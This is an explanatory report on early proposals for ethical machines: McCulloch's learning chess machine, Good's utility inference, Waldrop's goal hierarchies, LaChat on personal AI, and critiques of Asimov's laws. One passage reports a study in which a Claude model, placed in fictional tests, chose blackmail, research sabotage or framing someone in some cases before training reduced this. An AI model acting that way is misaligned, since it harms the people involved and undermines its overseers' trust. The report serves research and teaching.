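# Machine Ethics and Artificial Morality Before 2005: Early Proposals and the Origins of the Terms

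## What is machine ethics, and what counts as a precursor?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act on, or reason about, moral considerations. It draws on moral philosophy and computer science. Most accounts date the field to 2005, when Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, ran a symposium on it for the AAAI, the American society for artificial intelligence research. A journalist had already used the name in *AI Magazine* in 1987, and the idea is older than that. Before 2005, people in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), statistics, journalism, philosophy and computer science had all written about some version of a moral machine, mostly under other names.

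### Machine ethics and computer ethics

Suppose a care robot brings a patient the evening pills and the patient refuses them. The robot could accept the refusal, ask again in an hour, or call a nurse. Accepting respects the patient's right to decide, while calling the nurse may prevent harm. Which matters more depends on what a missed dose does and whether the patient understands the risk. Engineers cannot settle every such case in advance, so a robot that works alone needs a program that can weigh these considerations. Machine ethics includes the question of how to write such a program.

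Much simpler machines already raise the problem. In their 2011 anthology *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a mobile robot that does little more than give reminders. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, has her show it the empty pillbox, and then lectures her on the importance of taking it. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the woman knows. The robot also promises to remind her of her favourite television show, though it probably could not tell when another duty should come before a promise.

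Computer ethics, by contrast, is the study of how people ought to build and use computers. A programmer at a clinic could copy the patients' records and sell them to an advertiser. The programmer, not the database, decides whether to do so. The philosopher James Moor's *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) gave the subject its standard definition, as the analysis of what computer technology is and how it affects society, together with the framing and justification of policies for its ethical use. Moor's typical case is a "policy vacuum", in which computers let people do something new and nobody has settled what the rules should be. Often the concepts needed to write those rules are missing too. To write a rule protecting software, for instance, people must first decide whether a program is more like a text, which copyright covers, or more like a process, which a patent covers.

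Not every wrong that involves a computer belongs here. On Moor's account, a burglar who steals a computer from an office has committed ordinary theft. A bank's programmer who has the system pay the leftover fractions of a cent from interest calculations into a private account has also committed theft, but the computer is essential to that crime and conceals it, which raises a new question about how to detect and prevent such thefts.

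A company that makes care robots faces a question of computer ethics when it decides whether to sell one that sends video to relatives, and a question of machine ethics when it decides what the robot should do if the patient says no. The computer scientist James Gips drew this distinction in *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), setting aside "computers and ethics" as the more traditional topic. That topic is still by far the larger, according to *Machine Ethics*, a 2019 article by Winfield, Michael and colleagues that shares its title with the Andersons' book. The article divides the ethics of robots and AI into two branches, and the larger one covers how developers, manufacturers and operators should behave.

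Machines also differ in how much ethics is built into them. Moor's 2009 article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with a digital watch, which does some good by getting its owner to appointments on time but contains nothing to do with right and wrong. Moor calls a cash machine, which checks the balance and limits withdrawals, an implicit ethical agent because its designers built in safeguards for customers and the bank. An explicit ethical agent would itself hold ethical information, apply it to a range of situations, and find a reasonable way to act when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as ordinary adults, also have consciousness, intentions and free will.

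Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents because he thought implicit ones were too modest a goal and full ones too ambitious for the time being. The boundary between implicit and explicit agents is not sharp. Anderson and Anderson report the objection that a neural network trained on moral cases falls somewhere between the two, because it may contain no stated principle but its answers were not written in by a designer either.

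### Three families of moral theory

Anyone who wants a machine to weigh moral considerations has to say which ones and how much each counts. Most early authors took these considerations from the standard theories in moral philosophy, which fall into three families.

Consequentialist theories judge an act by how good its results are. Utilitarianism, the best known of them, adds up the well-being of everyone the act affects and counts each person equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for classic utilitarians, if breaking a promise is wrong, it is wrong because of its effects on other people, not because somebody promised.

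Deontological theories judge an act by rules or duties, and not only by its results. On such a view, a promise is binding because it is a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* notes that the name comes from the Greek word for duty. Because duties can conflict, many authors treat them as prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it.

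Virtue theories begin with character, and with the question of what sort of person to be. A virtue such as honesty is a settled disposition that shapes what someone notices, feels and wants as well as what they do, so someone who deals fairly only because they fear being caught does not have the virtue of honesty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) compares three approaches to ethics through a single case, in which someone plainly needs help. A utilitarian will point out that helping maximizes well-being, a deontologist will cite a rule, such as treating others as you would want to be treated, and a virtue ethicist will say that helping is charitable or benevolent. All three would help, and among people that agreement may be enough in practice. But a programmer has to build the reason into the machine as well as the verdict, and software that forecasts everyone's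 well-being is very different from software that applies a list of rules.

### Asimov's Three Laws

The rules that most people think of first come from science fiction. Isaac Asimov worked out the Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell, and they first appeared in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. In paraphrase:

1. A robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
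2. A robot must obey human orders, except where an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must preserve itself, except where this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov needed the Three Laws of Robotics for his plots. He had grown tired of stories in which a robot turns on its creator, and wanted robots that engineers had designed with safeguards, like any other machine.

Later authors kept returning to Asimov's laws partly because they were widely known, even among engineers. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his long fascination with robots to reading Asimov, and later had him write the foreword to a robotics manual. Susan Leigh Anderson (2011), in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, remarks that people who have just grasped what machine ethics is about often reply that Asimov has already supplied the ideal rules. Writers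 on the subject therefore had to address the laws first. The laws also look programmable, since they are three short rules ranked by priority, and the ranking is meant to settle conflicts.

Asimov's stories also work out the faults in his laws. The information technology consultant Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read them as one long thought experiment about a design. In Asimov's robots, each law acts with a strength that varies with the circumstances, so the Second Law (obedience) does not always override the Third (self-protection). In "Runaround", a robot has a weak order to approach a source of danger and a strong tendency to protect itself. At some distance from the danger the two balance, and the robot circles at that distance, neither obeying nor retreating.

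A strict ranking would resolve this deadlock but create other problems. Moor observes that if the First Law always takes priority, robots might have to roam the world looking for harm to prevent, and a robot assistant might block many of its owner's plans because they carry some risk. A strict ranking also doesn't help when two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one, because the conflict is then within a single law.

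Other failures that Clarke collects come from wording. A robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it and wrecks the controls, because the man who gave the order had human strength in mind. In another story, robots keep "rescuing" workers from brief and fairly harmless exposure to radiation, so officials obtain robots whose First Law lacks the clause against allowing harm through inaction. Without that clause, the remaining ban on injuring humans no longer reliably protects them. A robot could let a heavy weight fall towards someone, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then choose not to.

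Gips objected instead that these are "laws for slaves", and that a robot ought to behave more like an equal and more like an ethical person. Susan Leigh Anderson argues that Asimov came to agree, and that "The Bicentennial Man", his 1976 story about a robot called Andrew, amounts to a rejection of the laws. This objection is narrower than Clarke's because it applies only to robots enough like Andrew for servitude to wrong them. Nobody thinks that of a machine that hands out pills, whereas ambiguous words and deadlocks would cause problems in any robot that ran on the laws. The habit of starting from Asimov lasted. Twenty years after Gips, Anderson and Anderson (2011) still began *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their anthology's part on methods, with the Three Laws, by way of Gips's dismissal of them.

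### Two motives

People have wanted ethical machines for two reasons, which the philosopher Marcello Guarini calls practical and reflexive, and one person can have both. Those with a practical motive want a machine to behave acceptably when it is put to use. Those with a reflexive motive want to understand ethics, and they build a machine, or work out how one might be built, to find out what a moral theory involves.

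Guarini rightly resists calling these the engineering side and the philosophical side. An engineer who only wants a safe care robot still has to answer the philosophical question of what it should do when a patient refuses treatment, and programming a theory to test it soon forces a philosopher to deal with data structures and missing information.

The motive for building a program changes what counts as success. A hospital program that breaks down on hard cases has failed at its job, but the same breakdown can be a useful result for a program built to examine a moral theory, because it may expose a gap that centuries of writing about the theory had hidden.

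The early writers can be sorted fairly well by whether their aims were practical, theoretical or both. Clarke's aim was practical. He asked whether any set of rules could reliably control machines that act partly on their own. The philosopher Peter Danielson wanted to answer a question in moral theory, and his *Artificial Morality* (1992) tests moral principles by programming them into agents that play games. Gips stated both motives. He hoped for robots that would be useful as actors and advisors, and for a better grasp of ethics from the attempt to program it. Moor also gave both reasons in 2009, arguing that armed drones made the subject unavoidable and that programming an abstract idea does much to refine it.

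### What counts as a precursor

Machine ethics looks older or younger depending on what one counts. Winfield and colleagues date the earliest works on machine ethics to less than twenty years before their own article, which leaves out Gips, Danielson and everyone else who wrote before about 2000. This report uses a wider definition, under which a precursor is a text from before 2005 that proposes or analyses moral reasoning, or moral constraint, in the machine itself.

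The last four words of that test account for most of the exclusions. They exclude Moor's 1985 essay, which is about policies for people, even though Moor later became one of the main writers on ethical machines. They also exclude general warnings that machines may become dangerous or replace humanity, such as Samuel Butler's 1863 speculation that machines might be our successors, because such warnings don't propose what should go into the machine. A manual on fail-safe switches is excluded because it describes a constraint in the machine but doesn't present it as a moral one. An argument that machines cannot be moral does count if it examines what moral reasoning in a machine would require. Asimov's stories are excluded only because they are fiction, but Clarke's analysis of them is included.

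The list gives the main works by the year each was first presented at a meeting or published. McCulloch's 1952 talk was published in 1956, and Gips's 1991 workshop paper came out as a book chapter in 1995.

- **1952:** Warren McCulloch, *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*
- **1974:** Laszlo Versényi, *Can Robots Be Moral?*
- **1982:** I. J. Good, *Ethical Machines*
- **1986:** Michael LaChat, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*
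- **1987:** M. Mitchell Waldrop, *A Question of Responsibility*
- **1991:** James Gips, *Towards the Ethical Robot*
- **1991:** Umar Khan, *The Ethics of Autonomous Learning Systems*
- **1991:** Jack Adams-Webber and Kenneth Ford, *A Conscience for Pinocchio*
- **1992:** Peter Danielson, *Artificial Morality*
- **1993–94:** Roger Clarke, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*
- **1994:** Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, *The First Law of Robotics*
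- **1995:** Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in Truth-Teller*
- **2000:** Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*
- **2003:** Bruce McLaren, *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*
- **2004:** Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*
- **2004:** Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, *Towards Machine Ethics*

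## Who wrote about ethical machines before 1987?

The earliest of these texts is a talk that Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist and a leading figure in cybernetics, gave to a conference on science, philosophy and religion in New York in September 1952. It came out as *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* (1956). McCulloch uses the phrase "ethical robots" only in the title. In the text he writes of "ethical machines", which the statistician I. J. Good chose as a title thirty years later. McCulloch wanted to show that the new theories of feedback and information had some bearing on social problems, and his main example was a machine that learns to play chess.

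### Learning the rules by playing

McCulloch used the word "ethics" in an unusual sense, to mean conduct that develops when individuals associate with one another and that serves the purposes their association creates. When two chess players meet, for example, they acquire an aim that neither could pursue alone, and conduct that keeps the game going is ethical in this sense. He limited his model to two players because any two of three can combine against the third, and he warned readers not to treat it as an analysis of larger groups. He also declined to say which conduct is good. He told his audience that science does not deal with good and evil, but that it can observe the choices organisms and machines make and look for their causes.

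The machine depends on negative feedback, in which a device detects how far it is from a target state and acts to reduce the gap, as a radio's automatic volume control does. McCulloch was mainly interested in feedback loops that pass through the environment, so that the target is something in the world. If the environment contains other machines with their own targets, the first machine has to allow for those targets, even if only to use the other machines. McCulloch conceded that this falls short of Kant's Categorical Imperative, which forbids treating people merely as means, but he thought it might be enough for "an ethic of enlightened selfishness".

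McCulloch never built the chess machine, but he described what its circuits would have to do. It starts with two drives, one to play whenever it finds an opponent and one to win. It has no built-in rules for how the pieces move, so its first moves are almost random. When it makes an illegal move, the opponent stops playing, which leaves the first drive unsatisfied. McCulloch borrowed the next step from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A failure disrupts the internal state that led to it, while a success leaves that state alone. The machine also stores a record of which conduct led to which result in past games. Illegal moves gradually become rare, and the machine works out the rules by induction, using the same circuits that improve its play. Estimates at the time put the storage it would need at about 10<sup>13</sup> bits. McCulloch later added that even the idea of winning need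 not be built in, provided that opponents also quit when a beginner makes too many losing moves.

McCulloch compared this machine with two others that might play just as well, one programmed with the rules in advance and one wired so that it can make only legal moves. He called the self-taught machine ethical, the programmed one moral and the hard-wired one virtuous. He thought people were a mixture. Some of their conduct is instinctive, some is instilled by families and teachers, and they become ethical only to the extent that living in a society forces them to keep adjusting.

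McCulloch's ethical machine has the advantage that it can join a society that plays Go or checkers and learn that game too. But it can never establish the rules with certainty. After many chess games in which each player moves one piece at a time, it will infer that moving two at once is forbidden, and the first opponent who castles will prove it wrong. If its opponents cheat consistently, it will treat the cheating as part of the game, a situation he thought politicians knew well.

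The joke about cheating points to a serious problem. The machine's only standard is what its opponents tolerate, so it would learn the customs of a gang as readily as those of a chess club. McCulloch could accept this because he had set out to explain how conduct arises, not to say which conduct is right. Making a machine behave well would require a standard beyond what its opponents tolerate.

His method also needs an opponent who can refuse to continue. A chess player can stop playing against a machine that moves its rook diagonally, but a patient who depends on a care robot for pills and meals may not be able to refuse anything. The robot would then lose nothing by behaving badly, so it would have no reason to change.

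### Preferences that run in a circle

McCulloch argued that a nervous system, or a machine, can have values that cannot all be ranked on a single scale. The common view that a lesser good should give way to a greater one when they conflict requires such a scale.

Take three acts, A, B and C, no two of which are possible together, and give each its own circuit. Let circuit A inhibit circuit B, so that when both are active the machine does A. Let B inhibit C in the same way. That leaves the connection between A and C, and a designer can make it in either direction:

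- **A inhibits C.** A then wins against both of the others and B wins against C. This is a hierarchy with A at the top.
- **C inhibits A.** A then wins against B, B wins against C, and C wins against A. McCulloch called this a heterarchy.

The heterarchy has no highest good, because each act loses to one of the others. Nobody can give the three acts numerical values either. If A is worth more than B, and B more than C, then A must be worth more than C, yet the wiring makes the machine choose C over A. McCulloch said that a nervous system of only six cells could have this property.

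He thought real animals had circular preferences too. He reported that male rats deprived of food and sex will choose food over sex, sex over avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock over food. He mentioned the experiment only in passing, without a reference, so it is weak evidence. But he had also found circular preferences in his own work on aesthetics, when he compared divided rectangles two at a time.

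Voting can also produce it. Suppose three people sit round a table, and each most wants to be elected but otherwise prefers the neighbour on the right. If two of them stand for election, the third casts the deciding vote for the neighbour on the right. Whichever two stand, the loser would have beaten the person who stayed out.

A machine with circular preferences still acts, but its choice can depend on the order in which it compares the options. For example, a care robot might prefer accepting a patient's refusal to asking again, asking again to calling the nurse, and calling the nurse to accepting the refusal. Each preference could look sensible alone. If the robot first compares accepting with asking again, and then compares the winner with calling the nurse, it calls the nurse. If it first compares asking again with calling the nurse, and then compares the winner with accepting, it accepts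 the refusal, even though the patient and the illness are the same.

Decision theorists usually treat circular preferences as a fault. An agent that will pay a penny to exchange B for A, another to exchange A for C, and a third to exchange C for B ends up with what it started with, three pennies poorer. McCulloch saw no reason to expect that a hierarchy had greater survival value than a heterarchy. He may have been right about rats, since nobody offers them such trades, but if a machine that deals with people has circular preferences, someone who discovers them can exploit them. Either way, a designer can't assume that a machine which learns its values from experience, as McCulloch's did, will end up with values that can be ranked on a single scale.

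### Trading life for property

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers well, debated in *Science* whether machines could become dangerous. *AI Ethics Throughout the Years*, an extract from a later dissertation, summarizes the dispute. Wiener held that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, and so may be effective and dangerous. Samuel replied that machines do only what people instruct them to do, but he allowed a possible exception for neural nets, because people would not know their internal connections and so could not predict exactly what they would do.

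Thirteen years later, a forecasting study went beyond the question of danger and considered what rules a robot would need. Firschein, Fischler and two colleagues, who worked at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, presented *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1973) at that year's main international AI conference. They divided the field into areas and listed products that might come out of it. They then asked AI experts when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale, and whether its uses and effects were possible and desirable.

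For this second part they used the Delphi method, a survey in rounds. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organizers send back the combined answers, and each expert can then revise their own. Forty-one experts took part in the three rounds, spending about five hours each on the study. *Intelligent Machines Are on the Way*, their follow-up article in *IEEE Spectrum* (1974), the magazine of the American electrical engineers' institute, gives these details.

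They acknowledged the weaknesses. Some experts disagreed with the approach but answered half-heartedly rather than take the trouble to revise the questionnaire. Each expert also had to rate his or her own expertise, but real experts tended to be modest and novices generous, so the ratings bunched in the middle and the best-informed answers counted for less than they should have. The authors tried to correct for this but knew of no valid way to remove the problem.

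The forecasts were too optimistic. The study predicted that by the early 1980s there would be prototypes of a robot tutor that could teach almost as well as a human teacher. It also predicted that by 1980 people would be able to teach a machine a new game as they would teach a human opponent, which is close to what McCulloch had imagined. In 1974 programmers still had to work out each game separately and put it into the machine, so in McCulloch's terms the game programs of the time were moral machines, not ethical ones.

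In the passage that matters most for machine ethics, Firschein and colleagues pointed out that society observes many ethical rules and trade-offs without stating them, and that somebody would have to turn some of these into algorithms. A robot might need rules for trading life against property. *AI Ethics Throughout the Years* quotes their example: "when is it allowable to wreck an automobile to avoid killing an animal?"

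The example is well chosen because most people would brake hard for a dog and accept a dented bumper, and few would drive into a wall to save a squirrel, but hardly anyone could say where the line falls. Asimov's laws protect only humans, so a robot car that followed them would have to save itself and hit the dog. The dissertation extract treats the passage as a timid early version of the trolley problems that writers on driverless cars took up decades later. "Timid" is fair, because the passage raises the question without proposing a rule.

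The *IEEE Spectrum* article then asked who decides whether an algorithm that encodes a matter of judgement is antisocial, and who checks it. It argued that the question was already practical, because some mobile robots were fast and powerful enough to injure people. It suggested a review board like those in medicine, with members from AI research and, where needed, from law and politics. The board could set standards, recommend legislation and suggest safety guidelines for robots that work among people. In the terms of the previous section, the board belongs to computer ethics and the trade-off rule to machine ethics. The proposal needed both, because the quality of a rule about lives and property depends on the people who approve it.

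None of this settles whether a robot that followed an approved rule would be moral or would only behave as a moral agent does. The philosopher Laszlo Versényi made this question the title of a 1974 article in the journal *Ethics*, *Can Robots Be Moral?* The answer depends largely on the definition. By McCulloch's definition, a chess machine programmed with the rules is already moral. Both that machine and the self-taught one fall far short of the standard Moor later set for full ethical agents, who have consciousness and free will. An engineer deciding what a robot car should do about a dog in the road can leave the question open, but somebody who wants to blame the robot afterwards has to answer it.

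### Inferring ethics from examples

In a 1972 poll, the British researcher Donald Michie asked a group of AI researchers about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered this question thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, wrote in the 1960s about an "ultra-intelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He thought that ethics gave people one reason to be less afraid of such a machine. His short chapter *Ethical Machines* appeared in 1982, in the tenth volume of the *Machine Intelligence* series, although one online bibliography dates it to 1986.

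Good divided the problem into two tasks for people, defining the ethical principles and building machines that obey them. On the first, he leaned towards the principle of maximizing expected utility. Under this principle, an agent lists the possible outcomes of each act, multiplies the value (or "utility") of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. It then chooses the act with the highest total.

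Good acknowledged that the principle of maximizing utility has difficulties as a basis for ethics. It is reasonably clear for one person with settled wants, but an ethical machine has to consider many people. Its designers must decide whose utilities count, including whether to count those of animals and future generations, and how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. If McCulloch was right about heterarchies, some agents have no utilities to maximize, because their preferences cannot be placed on a single scale.

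Good planned to give the machine many examples of conduct that people call ethical, along with examples of discussions about ethics, so nobody would have to answer all these questions beforehand. From these examples, the machine would formulate one or more general theories, each consistent, and detailed enough for the machine to work out what it implies in most realistic situations. Good thought of Asimov's laws as qualitative guidelines and meant his machine to produce something much more specific. The applications he had in mind included medical consultation and legal information retrieval.

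Like McCulloch's chess player, this machine learns from what others do. The discussions are an important addition because a machine that sees only conduct will learn common vices along with everything else. If it also reads people's arguments about conduct, it can learn that a practice is widespread and that many people condemn it.

The demand for consistency is harder to meet. People's moral judgements conflict, so any consistent theory must reject some of the examples, and different theories will reject different ones. Good's phrase "one or more" allows for several theories, but someone must still choose between them.

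A method already existed for part of the plan. In 1970, Good and the physician W. I. Card had published an algorithm for estimating the utilities implicit in medical consultants' decisions. It is based on the idea that a choice made under known probabilities reveals something about what the chooser values.

Suppose a patient has a dangerous condition with probability *p*, and the consultant can operate or wait. Count the harm of operating on a healthy patient as 1, and call the harm of failing to operate on a sick one *L*. Waiting has an expected harm of *pL*, and operating has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. A consultant who minimizes expected harm will operate when

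*pL* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *L* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If the consultant operates on a patient whose probability is 10%, then *L* must be more than 9. If the same consultant waits when the probability is 5%, *L* must be less than 19. The consultant therefore regards a missed case as between 9 and 19 times as bad as a needless operation, though he or she might never have been able to state that range. Further decisions narrow the range, but they can also expose a contradiction. If the consultant waits with another patient at 20%, *L* would have to be less than 4, and no single value fits all three decisions. An analyst then has to treat one decision as a mistake or look for something that made that patient different.

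This is a good way to expose a hidden value judgement, but the number describes what the consultant values, which may not be what he or she ought to value. A consultant who gives too little weight to the pain of an unnecessary operation will produce a high *L*, and a machine that adopts the figure will operate too often. The patient might also weigh the two harms differently. Good's larger plan is less exposed to this problem because somebody has judged the conduct in its examples to be ethical, but it inherits any errors in those judgements.

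### Is such a machine a reason not to fear ultra-intelligence?

Good argued that an ultra-intelligent machine should be able to infer ethical systems and work out their consequences, and that this is one reason not to fear it. The argument addresses one kind of danger, because a machine that understood human ethics well would seldom misread an order as badly as the robots in Clarke's examples do.

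A machine could infer an ethical theory and still act against it. Good divided the problem into two parts, defining the principles and building a machine that obeys them. Inferring a theory belongs to the first part, and intelligence alone does not achieve the second. A fraudster may understand why fraud is wrong, and may be better at deceiving honest people because of knowing what they expect.

Companies now train language models on ethical material in a way that partly resembles Good's plan, and the results provide some evidence on this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on older versions of its Claude models. The researchers tested them in fictional situations where they could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical course in 22% of the tests. Training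 it on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate dropped to about 3%.

Another set of examples worked at least as well with far less text. In these, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice but doesn't have to act itself. The results support Good's decision to include discussions of ethics as well as examples of conduct.

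The resemblance is only partial, because Good wanted the machine to infer a theory that it could state and apply, while this kind of training changes a model's behaviour without producing a written theory. The model also does not have to find its principles unaided. People at Anthropic wrote them down in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and the researchers used it to improve the advice in their examples.

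Kutasov and colleagues' method bears on Good's argument because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice itself, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. A model that could give good ethical advice, at least with the text in front of it, had still chosen blackmail or something like it in about a fifth of the tests. Further training on its own advice reduced the rate to around 1%. The model's understanding of ethics was useful for producing training material, but the model needed deliberate training to act on that understanding.

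## What did AI Magazine propose in 1986 and 1987?

A few years after Good's chapter, the AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed two articles on the subject within a year, both by writers from outside the field. In the summer of 1986, Michael LaChat of the Methodist Theological School in Ohio asked whether it would be right to build a machine that counted as a person. In the spring of 1987, the science journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop asked what values much more ordinary programs contain, and used the phrase "machine ethics".

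Waldrop's article, *A Question of Responsibility*, is an excerpt from *Man-Made Minds*, a general book on AI published the same year. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of that book and one other, King observed that after thirty years researchers and critics still disagreed about whether AI was possible. Much of Waldrop's argument does not depend on the answer, because it applies to any program that makes decisions.

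### Values nobody meant to put in

Waldrop asked which decisions people should delegate to machines, and who is responsible for the results. Others had already proposed limits on what to delegate. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which says that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. Also in 1979, Moor took a less absolute view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. He thought people should find out case by case how competent a computer is at a given kind of decision, and what happens when they let it decide. His one fixed exception was decisions about our basic goals and values and the priorities among them, which he thought should stay with people because computers are supposed to serve human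 ends.

Waldrop also argued that intelligent machines will embody values, assumptions and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it, which makes that exception harder to apply. Good and Card's surgical example shows how this can happen. If a programmer has a diagnostic program recommend an operation whenever the probability of disease is above 10%, the programmer has in effect decided how much worse a missed case is than a needless operation, even if 10% was only a convenient round number.

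Waldrop argued that as machines become more intelligent, people need to think carefully and explicitly about the values built into them. He suggested that people may need "a theory and practice of machine ethics".

The last step is weaker than the others. The designers of a cash machine can deal with its values by thinking hard before they build it, without giving it any ethics to reason about. To get from careful design to machines that make ethical choices, Waldrop must also assume that intelligent machines will meet situations their designers did not foresee. That assumption is plausible, and the mention of growing intelligence suggests he had it in mind.

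Waldrop's second reason was of the kind Guarini calls reflexive. Trying to make computers intelligent had made people look harder at what intelligence is, and Waldrop expected that trying to build ethical machines would do the same for right and wrong. Philosophy and religion had worked on those questions for millennia, but always among people who shared a great deal. A computer has none of that background, so we would have to spell everything out. This part of the argument is weaker now, because language models learn from human writing much of what Waldrop expected people to have to explain.

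### Ranking the goals

Waldrop made one technical suggestion, that it might be possible to write a hierarchy of goals that embody ethical concepts. He saw a "glimmer" of how computers might make ethical choices in the work of the computer scientist Jaime Carbonell, who had shown that a hierarchy of goals can steer a program's reasoning in some directions and away from others. Carbonell's program POLITICS simulated how people with different ideologies understand the same world event. It interpreted a piece of news differently depending on whether it was given the goals of an American conservative or those of a liberal.

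The order of the goals matters, for example, when a home robot has the goals of keeping its owner's confidences and protecting his health. The owner has skipped his pills for two days and asked the robot not to tell anyone. His daughter phones to ask how he is. The robot can tell her about the pills or decline to discuss them.

With a strict hierarchy, the program compares the two options on the top goal and uses the next goal only if they tie. If keeping confidences ranks above the owner's health, the program declines to tell the daughter, and the owner's health has no effect on the choice. If the designer swaps the two goals, the program tells her, again based on the top goal alone.

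Most people would want the answer to depend on the pills. If they are vitamins, the robot should keep quiet, and if they are heart medicine, it should probably speak up. As long as skipping vitamins does the owner any harm at all, neither order of the goals gives that result:

| | Vitamins | Heart medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Confidences ranked first | Decline | Decline |
| Health ranked first | Tell | Tell |
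| What most people would want | Decline | Tell |

The designer could split the health goal in two and rank preventing serious harm above keeping confidences, and preventing minor harm below it. That gets both cases right, but someone then has to decide where serious harm begins and whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a heart attack counts. A long enough list of finely divided goals might cover most cases, but the designer would have done nearly all the moral reasoning in advance.

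Asimov's Three Laws are also a hierarchy, and Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* points out that their order is deliberate. If obedience ranked above the ban on harming people, a robot would injure anyone it was told to injure. Susan Leigh Anderson objects in an interview, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Moral Machines*, that whatever duty ranks first becomes absolute. She argues that every duty should be only prima facie, including the top one. Michael Anderson gives the example of a robot's duty to maintain itself, which should take priority when nothing else is pressing but give way when the robot's user would come to great harm.

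Waldrop said that the hard part would be formulating what the ethical concepts ought to be. That is hard, and Carbonell's method doesn't help with it, since POLITICS could run on either side's goals. But the pills example also shows that even a designer who has exactly the right two goals can't get the right behaviour by ranking them.

### LaChat on building a person

LaChat had expressed a similar doubt about hierarchies less than a year before, at the end of a much longer argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*. He complained that philosophers and theologians had said almost nothing about AI, and that the technical writers who discussed ethics mostly considered AI's effects on society. He wanted to consider what experimenters might do to the AI. His subject was a "personal AI", a machine intelligent enough to count as a person.

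LaChat had taught a course on minds, machines and morals with a mathematician in Minnesota. Most of the students began by flatly rejecting the idea that a machine could become a person, but later they doubted only that anyone would manage something so complicated. LaChat concluded that their initial rejection had depended on the belief that a mind can exist apart from a brain, and he knew of no evidence for that. If thought depends on what the brain's circuits do, other hardware that did the same things could in principle support it. He proposed using the Turing Test to decide whether a machine had become a person. In the test, an interrogator converses with an unseen machine and an unseen person and tries to tell them apart.

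LaChat then judged the project by the standards of medical research. The codes written after the Nazi atrocities put the subject's welfare before the benefit to society and are strictest about experiments not meant to help the subject. Building a personal AI is such an experiment, because no subject exists to be helped until it succeeds. LaChat rejected the comparison with parents, who also create people without asking them, because humanity needs reproduction to survive and does not need a personal AI. People have also learned from long experience how to protect a fetus, but nobody knows what would damage a mind under construction. Finding out whether such a mind must be able to feel pain might cause pain.

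LaChat concluded that the experiment is prima facie immoral, though it might become legitimate if the builders could guarantee the conditions of a sound birth beforehand. These conditions would be demanding. Going through the United Nations' 1948 declaration of human rights, LaChat noted that the ban on slavery seems to rule out the usual purpose of a robot. Even a paid robot built for a single task troubled him, and he compared it to a baby engineered without arms to become a great soccer player. He then conceded that all this was "somewhat silly", since developers would probably build such systems in layers and consciousness might emerge unplanned, when it was too late for guarantees.

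The earlier parts of LaChat's article concern how people should treat machines. The final part asks whether an AI could itself be moral, which makes the article a precursor of machine ethics. LaChat dealt with free will fairly quickly. Except when it comes to punishment, he saw little practical difference between saying that people choose freely and saying that causes determine their choices. He added that if freedom does emerge from a complex enough brain, it might also emerge from a complex enough machine.

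LaChat found emotion more difficult. He used the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, in which calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the relevant facts, is unbiased, is free of disturbing passions, and can vividly imagine how everyone involved feels. An unemotional machine might do better than a person on the first three. A care robot, for example, could remember every dose a patient had missed without resenting the patient. But it would also have to understand what the refusal means to the patient. LaChat thought this would certainly involve emotion, though he saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have that ability.

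The remaining problem was casuistry, the application of general rules to particular cases. LaChat took his rules from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, whose list of prima facie duties includes keeping promises, telling the truth, making amends, showing gratitude, doing good and not doing harm. Ross did not fully rank these duties. He held that the duty not to harm is generally stricter than the duty to do good, but otherwise left conflicts between them to a person's perception of the case.

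LaChat criticized Asimov's First Law for combining the duty not to harm with a duty to prevent harm, which gives a robot no guidance when it can save one person only by injuring another. He also asked whether every robot should go to Pakistan to do the most good, more than twenty years before Moor raised a similar worry. The Third Law leaves no room for heroism. People praise a man who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, and would not blame him if he hadn't, but Asimov's laws would require a robot to do it.

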